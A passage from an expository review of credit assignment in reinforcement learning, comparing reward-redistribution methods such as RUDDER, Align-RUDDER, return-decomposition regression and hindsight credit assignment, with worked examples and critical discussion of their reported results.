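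The second task, The Choice, is meant to be hard for Monte Carlo methods. Only the first action matters, and choosing correctly earns a small bonus. The agent then moves at random between states that either add to the final score or leave it unchanged, and this noise hides the bonus. At a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER needed about 3,500 episodes, Monte Carlo 10,900 and Q-learning 66,000. At a delay of 35, the figures were about 3,900, 50,000 and 383,000. The task suits RUDDER because the network can learn how much each random step adds and credit that amount to the step, so the noise no longer affects the credit given to the first action.

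The third task, Trace-Back, is the grid with 20 moves in which only the first two count. The team also ran it with other delays, changing the size of the grid to match. The mean numbers of episodes were:

| Method | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| RUDDER, two versions | 906–1,186 | 1,049–1,159 |
| Look-back advice, three potentials | 10,982–21,715 | 35,852–113,873 |
| Potential-based shaping, three potentials | 37,033–46,707 | 170,455–189,870 |
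| Look-ahead advice, three potentials | 43,089–50,340 | 181,974–210,030 |
| Q-learning with traces, no shaping | 44,017 | 186,874 |
| SARSA (a related TD method) with traces, no shaping | 48,158 | 273,061 |

At a delay of 20, RUDDER learned more than 30 times as fast as the best variant of look-back advice and about 150 times as fast as ordinary shaping, which was hardly faster than no shaping. The best look-back variant used the LSTM's predictions as its potential, so its bonuses were the closest to RUDDER's step rewards. It learned nearly eight times as fast as SARSA, the algorithm it was built on. This supports the idea that changes in a good prediction make useful rewards, whether the method is called shaping or redistribution.

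The comparison leaves out Monte Carlo estimation. The reason given in the main text is that Monte Carlo does not transfer information back, but according to the appendix it can solve this task "very fast". The large advantage is therefore over methods that pass values back one step at a time, which Monte Carlo, a much simpler method, would also have beaten on this task.

In Trace-Back, Q-learning took about 4.5 times as long when the delay doubled from 6 to 12, and 4.2 times as long when it doubled from 10 to 20. Its learning time thus grew roughly with the square of the delay. RUDDER's learning time barely changed, so its advantage grows with the delay. But these results don't support the paper's description of RUDDER as exponentially faster on these tasks, because exponential growth would have produced a much larger factor for the second doubling.

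### Fifty-two Atari games

To test RUDDER on harder problems, the team added it to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They trained agents on 52 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with three random seeds. The RUDDER agent learned from a mix of the original and redistributed rewards. To make the comparison fairer, the team also used the safe exploration in PPO without redistribution and tuned the shared settings for PPO alone.

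RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and PPO in 20. At the end of training, RUDDER scored higher in 29 games and PPO in 23. These margins are small, since a fair coin tossed 52 times gives 32 or more heads about 6% of the time and 29 or more about a quarter of the time.

The results look better in four games that the team selected because scoring well in them depends on learning from a delayed reward. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 820 to 1,350 in Venture and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. In Bowling, the redistributed reward went to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. One would expect better results in these games if the method works, since redistribution helps little when rewards are already prompt. But four selected games with three seeds each are too little evidence to establish this, and the LSTM caused most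 of the failures in other games.

These experiments date from 2018 and 2019 and compare RUDDER with the PPO of that period, so they can't show how it would do against current agents. Patil and colleagues mention a 2021 version by Widrich and colleagues that replaces the LSTM predictor with a modern Hopfield network, which retrieves stored patterns by their similarity to the input. Patil and colleagues themselves address RUDDER's need for many episodes with high returns.

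### Learning from a few demonstrations

In a task like finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, an agent exploring alone may never succeed, so the lessons buffer has nothing useful to store. People can provide demonstrations, but usually only a few, and an LSTM trained on so few generalizes badly. Patil and colleagues replace the LSTM with sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to compare proteins. Proteins with the same function in different species tend to share certain stretches, even when the parts in between differ. Successful demonstrations may likewise share a few essential events, with a lot of wandering in between.

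Align-RUDDER first groups similar changes of state into about 20 types of event, so that each demonstration becomes a short sequence of letters. It then lines up the demonstrations, adding gaps where necessary, so that matching events fall in the same column. Matching two events of type $i$ scores $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of all events that belong to that type, and a mismatch usually subtracts a little. Matches between rare events, such as making a particular tool, therefore score more than matches between common ones. A match scores 50 if its type makes up 2% of all events, but only 2 if its type makes up half.

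The alignment produces a profile, a table of how well each type of event fits each position. As the agent plays, the method matches its events so far, $\tau_t$, to the profile and calculates a score $S(\tau_t)$. The step reward is

$$R_{t+1}=C\,[S(\tau_t)-S(\tau_{t-1})],$$

where $C$ scales the scores to the size of the demonstrations' returns. As in RUDDER, a final correction makes the total exact. The steps rewarded are those that bring the agent closer to the common strategy in the demonstrations. An agent that finds a different and better strategy gets little along the way and most of its reward at the end.

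Patil and colleagues first compared alignment with the LSTM in a one-dimensional world where the agent must collect a key and open a chest. They trained both methods on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more. An important event counted as detected if the method assigned it more than the average reward in its sequence. On average, alignment detected 96% of these events and the LSTM detected 46%.

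The Align-RUDDER paper tested its method on two grids, divided into four and eight rooms, in which the agent had to reach a target within 200 steps. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy that made random moves 20% of the time. Across 100 trials for each setting, Align-RUDDER reached 80% of the demonstrations' average return in fewer episodes than the original RUDDER and three other methods that learn from demonstrations, as long as there were no more than ten demonstrations.

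The hardest test was a Minecraft competition task in which the agent starts with nothing and must gather materials and build a series of tools before it can mine a diamond. Patil and colleagues aligned the ten shortest of the 67 successful human demonstrations. They ignored the competition's rewards for intermediate items and gave a reward only for the diamond. From the alignment, they identified 31 sub-tasks and trained a separate agent for each, first by imitation and then with PPO, while a main agent decided which one to run.

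The system found a diamond in 0.1% of attempts. The rate is low because success requires completing all 31 sub-tasks in a row. It corresponds to a success rate of about 80% per sub-task; at 50%, the overall rate would be about one in two billion. In 2022 Patil and colleagues believed theirs was the first system to mine a diamond using sub-goals it had learned itself. A competing system, ForgER++, had reached 0.067% with hand-written rules for choosing sub-goals and no limit on training steps.

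It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to redistribution. The alignment identified the sub-goals, but imitation and the division into separate agents also contributed substantially. The imitation stage also seems to have used more than the ten aligned demonstrations. All ten reached the diamond, but according to the paper, later sub-tasks had less data because some demonstrations did not reach them.

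### Asking a language model what caused the outcome

A recent successor takes the location of the reward from a language model's general knowledge. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, introduce explanatory world models. After an episode, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their experiments) receives a record of the events and names the earlier events that best explain each outcome, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each. A fixed procedure then moves the reward to those events. If an outcome carries reward $m$, an earlier event $c$ with weight $w_c$ receives

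$$m\,\frac{w_c}{\sum_{c'}w_{c'}},$$

where the sum covers all the events named for that outcome whose weights exceed a threshold. The procedure can repeat this for each of those events, passing its share back to whatever explains it, up to a set depth.

Corcoll and colleagues give an example from Crafter, a simple survival game in the style of Minecraft. An episode ended with a reward of 4, made up of 0.5 for collecting wood, 1.5 for making a wooden sword and 2 for reaching stone. The first round moved the reward to these three achievements. The second kept the total at 4 but passed part of it back to the actions that had made those achievements possible, including placing a table and making a pickaxe, which would otherwise have received nothing. Collecting wood received the largest share, about 1.6 to 1.8, because several later achievements depended on it.

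The tests in Crafter moved all the reward to the end of the episode and limited episodes to 150, 300, 500 or 1,000 steps. PPO hardly improved on random play. LaRe uses a language model to describe the steps, then learns to convert the descriptions into rewards that match the return. It did nearly as well as the new method at 150 steps but only about half as well at 1,000. In WordCraft, a game of combining items to make new ones, all the methods learned the easier version. On the harder version, which has longer chains of combinations, the new method came close to the result achieved when the true recipes were supplied, while LaRe barely learned.

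Part of the advantage over PPO may come simply from moving the reward earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its size, so almost any redistribution would give early actions a stronger signal. The procedure preserves only the undiscounted total, so the best policy can change if the learning algorithm discounts afterwards. Because the procedure can only move existing rewards, an episode with a return of zero provides no information about which step went wrong. RUDDER would give a negative reward to the agent that took the key and then failed to open the door.

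Corcoll and colleagues also used their method to recommend videos in a simulation based on KuaiRand, a dataset of viewing records. The average return rose from 3.8 to 13.2, but they caution against crediting redistribution for the increase. The language model had inferred that users leave when recommendations repeat tags, and the team used an extended version of this rule to block repetitive videos.

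A separate experiment with film ratings isolates the effect of redistribution better, because the conditions differed only in how the reward was divided. The language model's division led to higher returns than an even split or a single reward at the end. It also beat the original step-by-step rewards, but those were an imperfect guide because they came from a different model of users' tastes than the one used in the test. Performance fell when the team removed the films' names from the prompt. In a similar test on KuaiRand, where the prompt identified videos mainly by anonymous codes, the method did worse than the original step-by-step rewards.

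## The view that step rewards can be learned from episode totals

RUDDER creates step rewards from changes in a prediction. A simpler approach is to assume that every step had a reward the agent didn't see, and that the return is the sum of these hidden rewards. Finding them is then a regression problem, like working out a shop's prices from receipts that list the quantities and the total but no item prices.

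Many scores are sums of this kind. Ren and colleagues give the examples of the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes and the number of products a factory makes in a given period. The step rewards may be hidden because they are impractical to measure, or because measuring would change them. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give the example of a person rating a self-driving car, who may refuse to score every action but could score a whole trip. They add that users who have to rate every stage of an interface may lose patience and give lower ratings. They call this setting trajectory feedback. After each episode, the agent observes the states, the actions and the sum of the rewards, but not the individual rewards.

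### Regression on totals

Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ occurs in episode $k$, and let $G_k$ be that episode's return. If $r(s,a)$ is the expected hidden reward, then

$$G_k=\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)+\text{noise}.$$

This is an ordinary linear regression with one unknown for each pair of state and action. Efroni and colleagues choose the estimates $\hat r$ that minimize

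$$\sum_k\Big(G_k-\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)\,\hat r(s,a)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{s,a}\hat r(s,a)^2,$$

where the small penalty $\lambda$ on large rewards guarantees a single answer. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network $\hat R_\theta(s,a)$ with parameters $\theta$ takes its place, and training minimizes the average squared error over the stored episodes:

$$L_{\text{LS}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\Big(G(\tau)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

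The agent then learns from $\hat R_\theta$ instead of the original reward. Unlike RUDDER, this method adds no compensation at the end of the episode, so return equivalence holds only as far as the fit is exact.

Efroni and colleagues prove that an agent can learn to act well from totals alone, even if it also has to learn how the environment responds to its actions. Their algorithm uses Thompson sampling. Before each episode it adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the data leave more doubt, and computes the best policy for the altered rewards. It also adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $N$ episodes, the regret is at most about

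$$S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt N,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms and assuming $SA\ge H$.

The total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound on that average. The bound also grows only polynomially with episode length. Efroni and colleagues note that if exploration is hard, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from the totals, without estimating step rewards, may need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length.

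The guarantee is still very loose. Suppose there are 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. No policy can lose more than 50 points per episode, and the bound doesn't improve on that until about 320 billion episodes. The standard bound for an agent that sees every reward does so after 400 episodes. These are worst-case figures, and Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove some of the gap. They also analyse an algorithm with a smaller bound for agents that already know the environment's transition probabilities, but before each episode the algorithm has to solve a problem that is computationally hard in general.

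### When the totals fit but the rewards are wrong

The regression can match every total and still get the step rewards wrong. Suppose an episode has two steps. The agent first chooses A or C, then B or D, and the state at the second step is the same whatever it chose first. The data contain only A-then-B episodes, with a return of 1, and C-then-D episodes, with a return of 0.

Any split of the return of 1 between A and B fits these data perfectly. Suppose B causes the reward, but the model assigns the full 1 to A and nothing to the other actions. It then predicts a return of 1 for A-then-D, which actually earns 0. An agent that learns from this model has no reason to prefer B to D.

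More episodes of the same two kinds wouldn't help, but a single A-then-D episode would. Writing each letter for its reward,

$$(A+B)+(C+D)=(A+D)+(C+B),$$

so returns of 1, 0 and 0 for the first three combinations mean that C-then-B must earn 1. The individual rewards are still not unique, because one could add any amount to both A and C and subtract it from both B and D. That change affects every episode equally and makes no difference to any choice. It is, in fact, a case of potential-based shaping. The agent therefore doesn't need the true step rewards, as long as the model predicts the right totals for the policies it might choose.

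This is why exploration is important in the theory. The random noise in Thompson sampling is large for combinations the data don't cover, so the agent will sooner or later try A-then-D. The neural-network methods below mostly leave exploration to the underlying learning algorithm. If the agent happens to choose D after A, the return of 0 corrects the model at the next fit. A model trained on a fixed set of past episodes can't be corrected this way.

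Real tasks also provide far too few totals to determine the reward for each step. A million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps provide only 1,000 totals. Ren and colleagues call the regression ill-posed for this reason and warn that some solutions fit the returns but do little to guide the agent. Methods therefore have to use something besides the totals to choose between solutions, and they differ mainly in what they use.

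### Giving every step the episode's return

The simplest choice is to treat all the steps in an episode alike. In 2020 Gangwani, Zhou and Peng introduced IRCR (iterative relative credit refinement), in which a step earns the average return of the episodes that contain it:

$$\hat R(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau)\mid (s,a)\in\tau\big].$$

IRCR gives each stored step the return of its own episode, rescaled to a standard range, so there is no reward model to train. The agent averages these rewards as it learns from many episodes, and an action that occurs mostly in high-return episodes ends up with a high reward on average.

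These rewards don't add up to the original return. In the key-and-door task, when the agent chooses at random, taking the key earns 0.5, waiting with it earns 0.5 and opening the door earns 1. The successful episode therefore totals 2 instead of 1, and an episode in which the agent takes the key but leaves the door shut totals 1 instead of 0. Dividing by the number of steps changes the scale of the rewards but not their relative sizes.

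The reason is that, with a terminal reward, the average return of the episodes containing an action is the action's value under the policy that produced the data. An algorithm that adds up these averages as rewards counts the same expected success several times. In this example the best policy still ranks first, but a policy that takes the key and never uses it ranks above one that leaves it, even though both earn nothing.

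### Between even credit and regression

Ordinary least squares has a practical problem too. To learn from one total, the computer has to evaluate the reward model at every step of the episode, and in the Atari game Pong an episode can exceed 20,000 steps. Randomized return decomposition, the method that Ren and colleagues propose, evaluates only $K$ randomly chosen steps out of $T$ and scales up their sum:

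$$L_K(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\Big(G(\tau)-\frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is the random set of $K$ steps. This is like estimating the total of a long receipt from a few of its lines.

Sampling saves computation, but it also changes what the model learns. Ren and colleagues prove that

$$L_K(\theta)=L_{\text{LS}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[T^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big[\hat R_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big]\cdot\frac1K\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big].$$

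Here $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within one episode. In the proof, the scaled-up sample equals the full sum on average, so its expected squared error is the squared error of the full sum plus the sampling variance. This variance is smallest when all the steps in an episode have similar predicted rewards, so the randomized loss is ordinary least squares plus a penalty for uneven credit.

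The length $K$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $K=T$ the model uses the whole episode and the penalty disappears. At $K=1$ the penalty has its full weight, and if all episodes are the same length, the best solution is IRCR's rule divided by $T$. For an episode of 1,000 steps and $K=64$, the penalty has about 1.5% of its full weight.

In the two-step example, suppose the model gives $a$ to A and $1-a$ to B, which fits the return of 1 for any $a$. With $K=1$, the model sees one of the two steps and doubles its reward, so the average squared error is $(1-2a)^2$. This is zero only for $a=0.5$, so the penalty selects an even split. The agent now has a reason to choose B, but also to choose A, which does nothing. The predicted return for A-then-D is 0.5, which is still wrong.

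Splitting credit evenly between two steps is a cautious guess when the data can't distinguish them. When the data can, a small penalty still lets the regression assign them different rewards. This suggests that a fairly large $K$ should work best, as long as it doesn't eliminate the penalty.

### Results on simulated robots

Most tests of these methods use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls a jointed body and usually has to move it forward. Normally the agent receives a reward at each step. Ren and colleagues withheld those rewards and gave the agent only their sum at the end of each episode, which could last up to 1,000 steps. They used $K=64$ and trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard continuous-control algorithm that can learn from both old and recent episodes.

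Over 30 runs per task, the randomized method generally learned faster than IRCR, RUDDER and two other methods, and reached better policies. In most tasks it also beat a version of itself with the variance penalty subtracted, so the penalty helps and isn't just a side effect of saving computation. Larger values of $K$, tested from 1 to 128, generally did better, but the gains were marginal in most tasks. The clear exception was HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early. The method came first in three of four Atari games, and IRCR beat it in the fourth.

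A later comparison gives a sense of the size of the differences. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, divided episodes into segments of 100 to 500 steps and revealed the sum of the rewards at the end of each segment. All three methods in the table used SAC for a million steps, and the scores are averages over three runs:

| Task | Reward left at the end of the segment | IRCR | Randomized return decomposition |
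|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | −115 | 215 | 2,601 |
| Hopper | 360 | 3,016 | 3,090 |
| HalfCheetah | −116 | 5,944 | 8,591 |
| Walker2d | 251 | 3,398 | 4,221 |

Moving the reward made a large difference in every case except IRCR on Ant. The advantage of randomized decomposition over IRCR is less certain. In another test, with segments of 25 to 200 steps and small gaps or overlaps between them, IRCR did better in three of the four tasks, scoring 3,353 on Hopper compared with 2,184 for randomized decomposition. Randomized decomposition's scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of more than 1,200 on Ant in the first test.

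In all these tests, the researchers computed the score by adding up step rewards. The results show that regression can work when its main assumption is true, but they are weaker evidence for tasks where nobody knows whether it is.

### Cutting the episode in two

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, argue that step-by-step regression ignores the order of events, while RUDDER's predictor concentrates on the total and pays too little attention to dividing it. Their method, Diaster, takes a middle course. It cuts each episode at a random point $c$ and trains a recurrent network $f$ to score the two parts so that

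$$f(\tau_{0:c})+f(\tau_{c:T})\approx G(\tau).$$

A step's contribution is the amount by which it raises the score of the episode so far, $f(\tau_{0:t+1})-f(\tau_{0:t})$. This difference depends on the whole history, so a second network learns the average difference for each state and action, and the agent uses that average as its reward. Lin and colleagues prove that if the scores fit the episode totals, the new rewards have the right total on average and rank the actions in every state as the original rewards do.

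Diaster beat RUDDER on all seven MuJoCo tasks tested, with five runs per task. It learned faster than IRCR and randomized decomposition on most tasks but was slightly behind both on HumanoidStandup. Lin and colleagues write that Diaster doesn't show overwhelming superiority. They also varied the number of cuts on four tasks and found that one or five worked best. Performance was poor with no cuts, where the network learns only to predict the total, and with a cut after every step, which reduces the method to ordinary step-by-step regression.

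Lin and colleagues assume that the return is a sum of step rewards, but suggest that their formulation relaxes this, since the score of a part can be any function of its steps. The relaxation is limited, because if the scores of the two parts add up to the return at every cut, the return must still be a sum of step rewards. To keep the total unchanged, moving the cut past one step must raise the first score by exactly as much as it lowers the second. The rise can depend only on that step and what came before, and the fall only on that step and what comes after. In a Markov decision process, any past that leads to a step can combine with any future that follows it, so this shared amount can depend only on the step itself and its position in the episode, which makes it a step reward.

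The cuts also do not resolve the A-and-B example, because the network can give A any score and B the rest and still fit both the whole episode and its two halves. Cutting probably helps by making the regression easier to learn, since the network scores only two parts at a time and each episode can be cut in many ways.

### Learning which variables affect the reward

Zhang, Du and colleagues, in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the choice of step rewards with a causal model. A state in MuJoCo is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, many of which may be irrelevant to the reward. Their method, generative return decomposition, learns on-off switches that determine which numbers in the state and action can affect the reward and which can affect the next state. It fits the step rewards to the return by least squares, with a penalty that favours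 fewer connections. The policy receives only the numbers that affect the reward, directly or through later states.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the hidden rewards are identifiable, meaning that they can be recovered from states, actions and returns. The proof assumes that the total is a sum, that the reward function stays the same over time, and that no unobserved variable influences both causes and effects. It also assumes faithfulness, which rules out data in which two variables look independent although one affects the other. The A-and-B example violates this assumption because, in its data, B does not help predict the return once you know whether the agent chose A, even though B is the cause.

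But the part of the proof that recovers the reward function doesn't rely on faithfulness. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of known functions and solves for the weights by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on their size. The penalty makes the solution unique even when the data aren't varied enough to determine the true reward. In the example, with one episode of each kind, A and B each get a reward of $1/(2+\lambda)$, which is close to half for small $\lambda$.

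On eight MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, the method beat IRCR and both versions of randomized decomposition. It scored about 15,000 on HalfCheetah, against 12,500 for the best of the others, and 6,500 on Ant, against 6,000. Part of the gain comes from giving the policy a simpler input, because performance fell in every task when the policy saw the full state again. In Ant, 84 of the 111 numbers in the state are unused, and adding random noise to them made the other methods worse but didn't affect the new one.

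The strength of the penalty on connections from state to reward has to suit the task. On Swimmer, the average score after a million steps was 159 with no penalty, 262 with a moderate one and 158 with one ten times stronger than that. If the penalty is too strong, the model drops variables that matter and the agent pursues the wrong goal.

### Asking for more totals

The most direct remedy for having too few totals is to collect more. Tang and colleagues study tasks that give a reward for each segment of an episode, which they call a bag, as when a driving instructor scores each stretch of road. Dividing a 1,000-step episode into 100-step bags provides ten totals instead of one, each covering far fewer steps. Bags of one step give ordinary reinforcement learning, and a bag that covers the whole episode gives trajectory feedback. If the step rewards in each bag add up to its total, the best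 policies don't change, by the same argument as for return equivalence.

Their reward model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reads the sequence of states and actions, and a final layer lets each step's reward depend on steps before and after it. The model learns to predict rewards that add up to each bag's total. It also learns to predict the next state, which teaches it how the environment works. Performance dropped when the team removed either the final layer or the next-state prediction.

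On the four tasks in the table above, the transformer scored 4,898, 3,448, 10,881 and 4,979, ahead of both other methods on all four. It kept its lead when the bag was the whole episode, so it doesn't depend on extra totals. Its main drawback is training time, which was 22 hours, about the same as for randomized decomposition, while IRCR needed one hour.

### Letting similar steps share evidence

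Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, object that the earlier methods treat step rewards as independent. They show that in HalfCheetah, a step with a high reward tends to be followed by another. They therefore model the reward function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the rewards of any two steps are related.

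The method needs a target for each step, although only the total is known. It takes the return and subtracts the current estimates for all the other steps:

$$\tilde r_i=G(\tau)-\sum_{t\ne i}\mu(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated mean reward. It then adjusts $\mu$ and the kernel to make these targets as likely as possible, and the agent learns from $\mu$. The total is still a sum of step rewards, so the method drops independence but keeps additivity. If the steps are unrelated and there is no noise, the loss reduces to ordinary squared error on the total, multiplied by half the episode's length.

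The targets carry less information than they seem to. Subtracting a step's own estimate from its target gives

$$\tilde r_i-\mu(s_i,a_i)=G(\tau)-\sum_t\mu(s_t,a_t),$$

which is the same number for every step: the error in the predicted total. The kernel can change how much each episode counts and how the correction is shared among its steps. Episodes full of near-identical steps count for less, and unusual steps tend to get a larger share of the correction. But any rewards that match all the totals have an error of zero, so the likelihood can't choose between them. In the A-and-B example the result depends on where training starts and on how the network generalizes.

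Xiao and Yu report faster learning and better final policies than earlier methods on several MuJoCo tasks. The computation grows with the cube of the episode's length, so an episode twice as long takes about eight times as much. They limit the computation by updating the reward model less often than the policy.

### When the score is not a sum

Suppose an agent picks a red or blue left shoe, then a red or blue right shoe, and scores 1 if they match. The state at the second step doesn't record the first choice. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, additive regression can do no better than predict 0.5 for every pair. Both colours then get the same reward at each step, so the agent learns nothing. If the state does record the first choice, the model can avoid this by giving the whole reward to a matching second shoe.

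Whether a score is a sum therefore depends on what the state includes. Any score can be written as a sum if the reward for a step may depend on other steps in the episode, as RUDDER's changes in prediction do. The regression methods make the restrictive assumption that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action. Ren and colleagues point out that without some such structure, an agent might in the worst case have to try every possible episode, and the number of possible episodes grows exponentially with their length.

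Efroni and colleagues expect their theory to extend to scores that are a known kind of function of a sum, such as a probability of success that rises with the total. Such a function can rank episodes in the same order as their totals and still change which policy is best. If the score is the square of the total, a policy that always reaches a total of 2 scores 4, and a policy that reaches 0 or 3 with equal probability scores 4.5 on average. An agent that maximizes the total would choose the lower-scoring first policy, because its average total is 2 rather than 1.5.

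Tang and colleagues tested three other scores: the sum of the squared step rewards (keeping their signs), the square of the sum, and a smoothed maximum that depends mostly on the best steps. Methods that rely on a plain sum did much worse, while the transformer stayed ahead in most tasks. The first score is still a sum over steps, so it tests a change in the size of the rewards more than a failure of additivity. The transformer is also trained to produce step rewards that add up to the total, but it can handle the other scores because each reward can depend on the surrounding steps.

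In two further tasks, the only reward was 1 for success at the end of the episode. In one, a simulated arm had to reach a target. SAC scored 532 with the delayed reward, IRCR scored 585 and the transformer scored 736. Randomized decomposition scored 347, so in this task the agent did worse with the reward learned by regression than with the delayed reward.

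## The view that the reward should stay put and credit be estimated in hindsight

An agent that learns from a bad reward model can pursue the wrong goal. One way to avoid this is to leave the reward as it is and improve the estimate of how much each action contributed to it. The agent can make that estimate after acting because, as Pignatelli and colleagues point out, learning usually happens after the episode ends, when the outcome is known.

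The methods in this family build on the policy gradient. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and after each batch of episodes the agent moves them in the direction that raises the expected return. REINFORCE, the basic version, estimates that direction from

$$\nabla_\theta V(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $G_t$ is the reward-to-go from step $t$. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so the agent reinforces each action in proportion to the rewards that followed it. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. But every action gets credit for every later reward, including rewards it had no influence on, so estimates from single episodes vary a lot.

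### Inferring the action from the outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) estimates how likely it is that the agent took an action, given what happened later, rather than predicting what the action will lead to. If the agent reached a later state $y$, the action's probability rises above $\pi(a\mid s)$ when the action made $y$ more likely, and stays at $\pi(a\mid s)$ when the action had nothing to do with reaching $y$.

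Bayes' rule turns this into a measure of credit:

$$\frac{P_\pi(a\mid s,\,s_k=y)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P_\pi(s_k=y\mid s,a)}{P_\pi(s_k=y\mid s)}.$$

The left side is the hindsight ratio. The right side is the factor by which the action changes the chance of being in $y$ after $k$ steps. With $r_\pi(y)$ for the average reward the policy earns in $y$, the action value becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a)&=r(s,a)+\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k\sum_y P_\pi(s_k=y\mid s,a)\,r_\pi(y)\\
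&=r(s,a)+\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k\sum_y P_\pi(s_k=y\mid s)\,\frac{P_\pi(a\mid s,s_k=y)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,r_\pi(y)\\
&=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k\,\frac{P_\pi(a\mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,r_k\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The average in the last line covers all episodes that pass through $s$, whichever action the agent took there, so a single episode can improve the estimates for actions the agent didn't try. The advantage weights each later reward by the ratio minus one, so a reward that the action didn't affect has zero weight.

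It is also possible to condition on the return instead of a state. The formula then averages only over episodes in which the agent took the action, which turns the ratio upside down:

$$A(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P_\pi(a\mid s,G)}\Big)\,G\;\Big|\;s,a\Big].$$

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for getting into a house. It takes the key with probability 0.25. It gets in 60% of the time with the key and 20% of the time without it, through a window. Its overall chance of getting in is $0.25\times0.6+0.75\times0.2=0.3$, and half of its successes involve the key.

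| | Takes the key | Leaves the key |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability under the policy | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability given that the agent got in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hindsight ratio | 2 | 2/3 |
| Action value (0.3 × ratio) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Advantage | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The return form gives the same advantages. A success with the key gets a credit of $1-0.25/0.5=0.5$ and happens 60% of the time, so the average credit is 0.3. A success through the window gets $1-0.75/0.5=-0.5$ and happens 20% of the time, so the average is −0.1. Leaving the key gets negative credit even when the episode succeeds, because success is evidence that the agent did something else.

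The return form also requires that every action could have produced every possible return. Suppose the window is locked, so the agent can't get in without the key. Leaving the key then always returns 0, and the formula gives it an advantage of 0. Its true advantage is −0.15, since the average return is now 0.15. Taking the key still gets its correct advantage of 0.45, so the formula gives a gap of 0.45 between the two actions instead of 0.6.

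### Exact and learned ratios

An agent can learn the hindsight probabilities by ordinary classification. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov and colleagues (2021) describe training a classifier on pairs of states from the same episode to predict which action the agent took in the first state. Harutyunyan and colleagues expect this to be easier than learning to simulate the environment, because there are usually far fewer possible actions than states.

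The state form gives the true gradient of the original return on average if the probabilities are exact, and so does the return form if its extra condition also holds. Neither form is guaranteed to do so when the probabilities are learned. Hindsight methods have no equivalent of RUDDER's compensation at the end of an episode, so a systematic error in the classifier affects every update. They also divide by learned probabilities, so a small error in a probability near zero can greatly change the ratio. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addresses the practical difficulties of estimating this ratio.

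The correct ratio also changes as the agent learns. If the agent in the open-window example starts taking the key 75% of the time, 90% of its successes will involve the key, and the ratio for taking it falls from 2 to 1.2. A classifier trained on older episodes would still estimate that 50% of successes involve the key. Dividing that estimate by the new policy's 75% gives a ratio of 2/3, so taking the key would look like a mistake.

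Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both forms on three small problems, with 100 runs each, and trained the classifier alongside the policy. In the first problem, the agent moved along a chain of states, lost 1 point per step, and could jump to the end at any time. The state form learned the shortcut faster than a standard policy gradient did. Its advantage was greatest when the policy rarely took the shortcut, because the standard method then had few examples to learn from.

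In the second problem, only the first choice mattered, and its effect appeared only after a series of noisy rewards. The state form performed best despite the noise. The return form did about as well as the standard method, because it had to learn the distribution of the noise before returns became informative. The third problem was a single choice between two actions with similar, noisy rewards. Both forms beat the standard method, but when the agent could not observe which state it had reached, only the return form still did. These experiments show that the formulas work as intended, but the problems are tiny, and the paper leaves larger ones to future work.

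### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a friendly football match. Alice plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. If Alice learned by REINFORCE, the win would make all her mistakes more likely next time.

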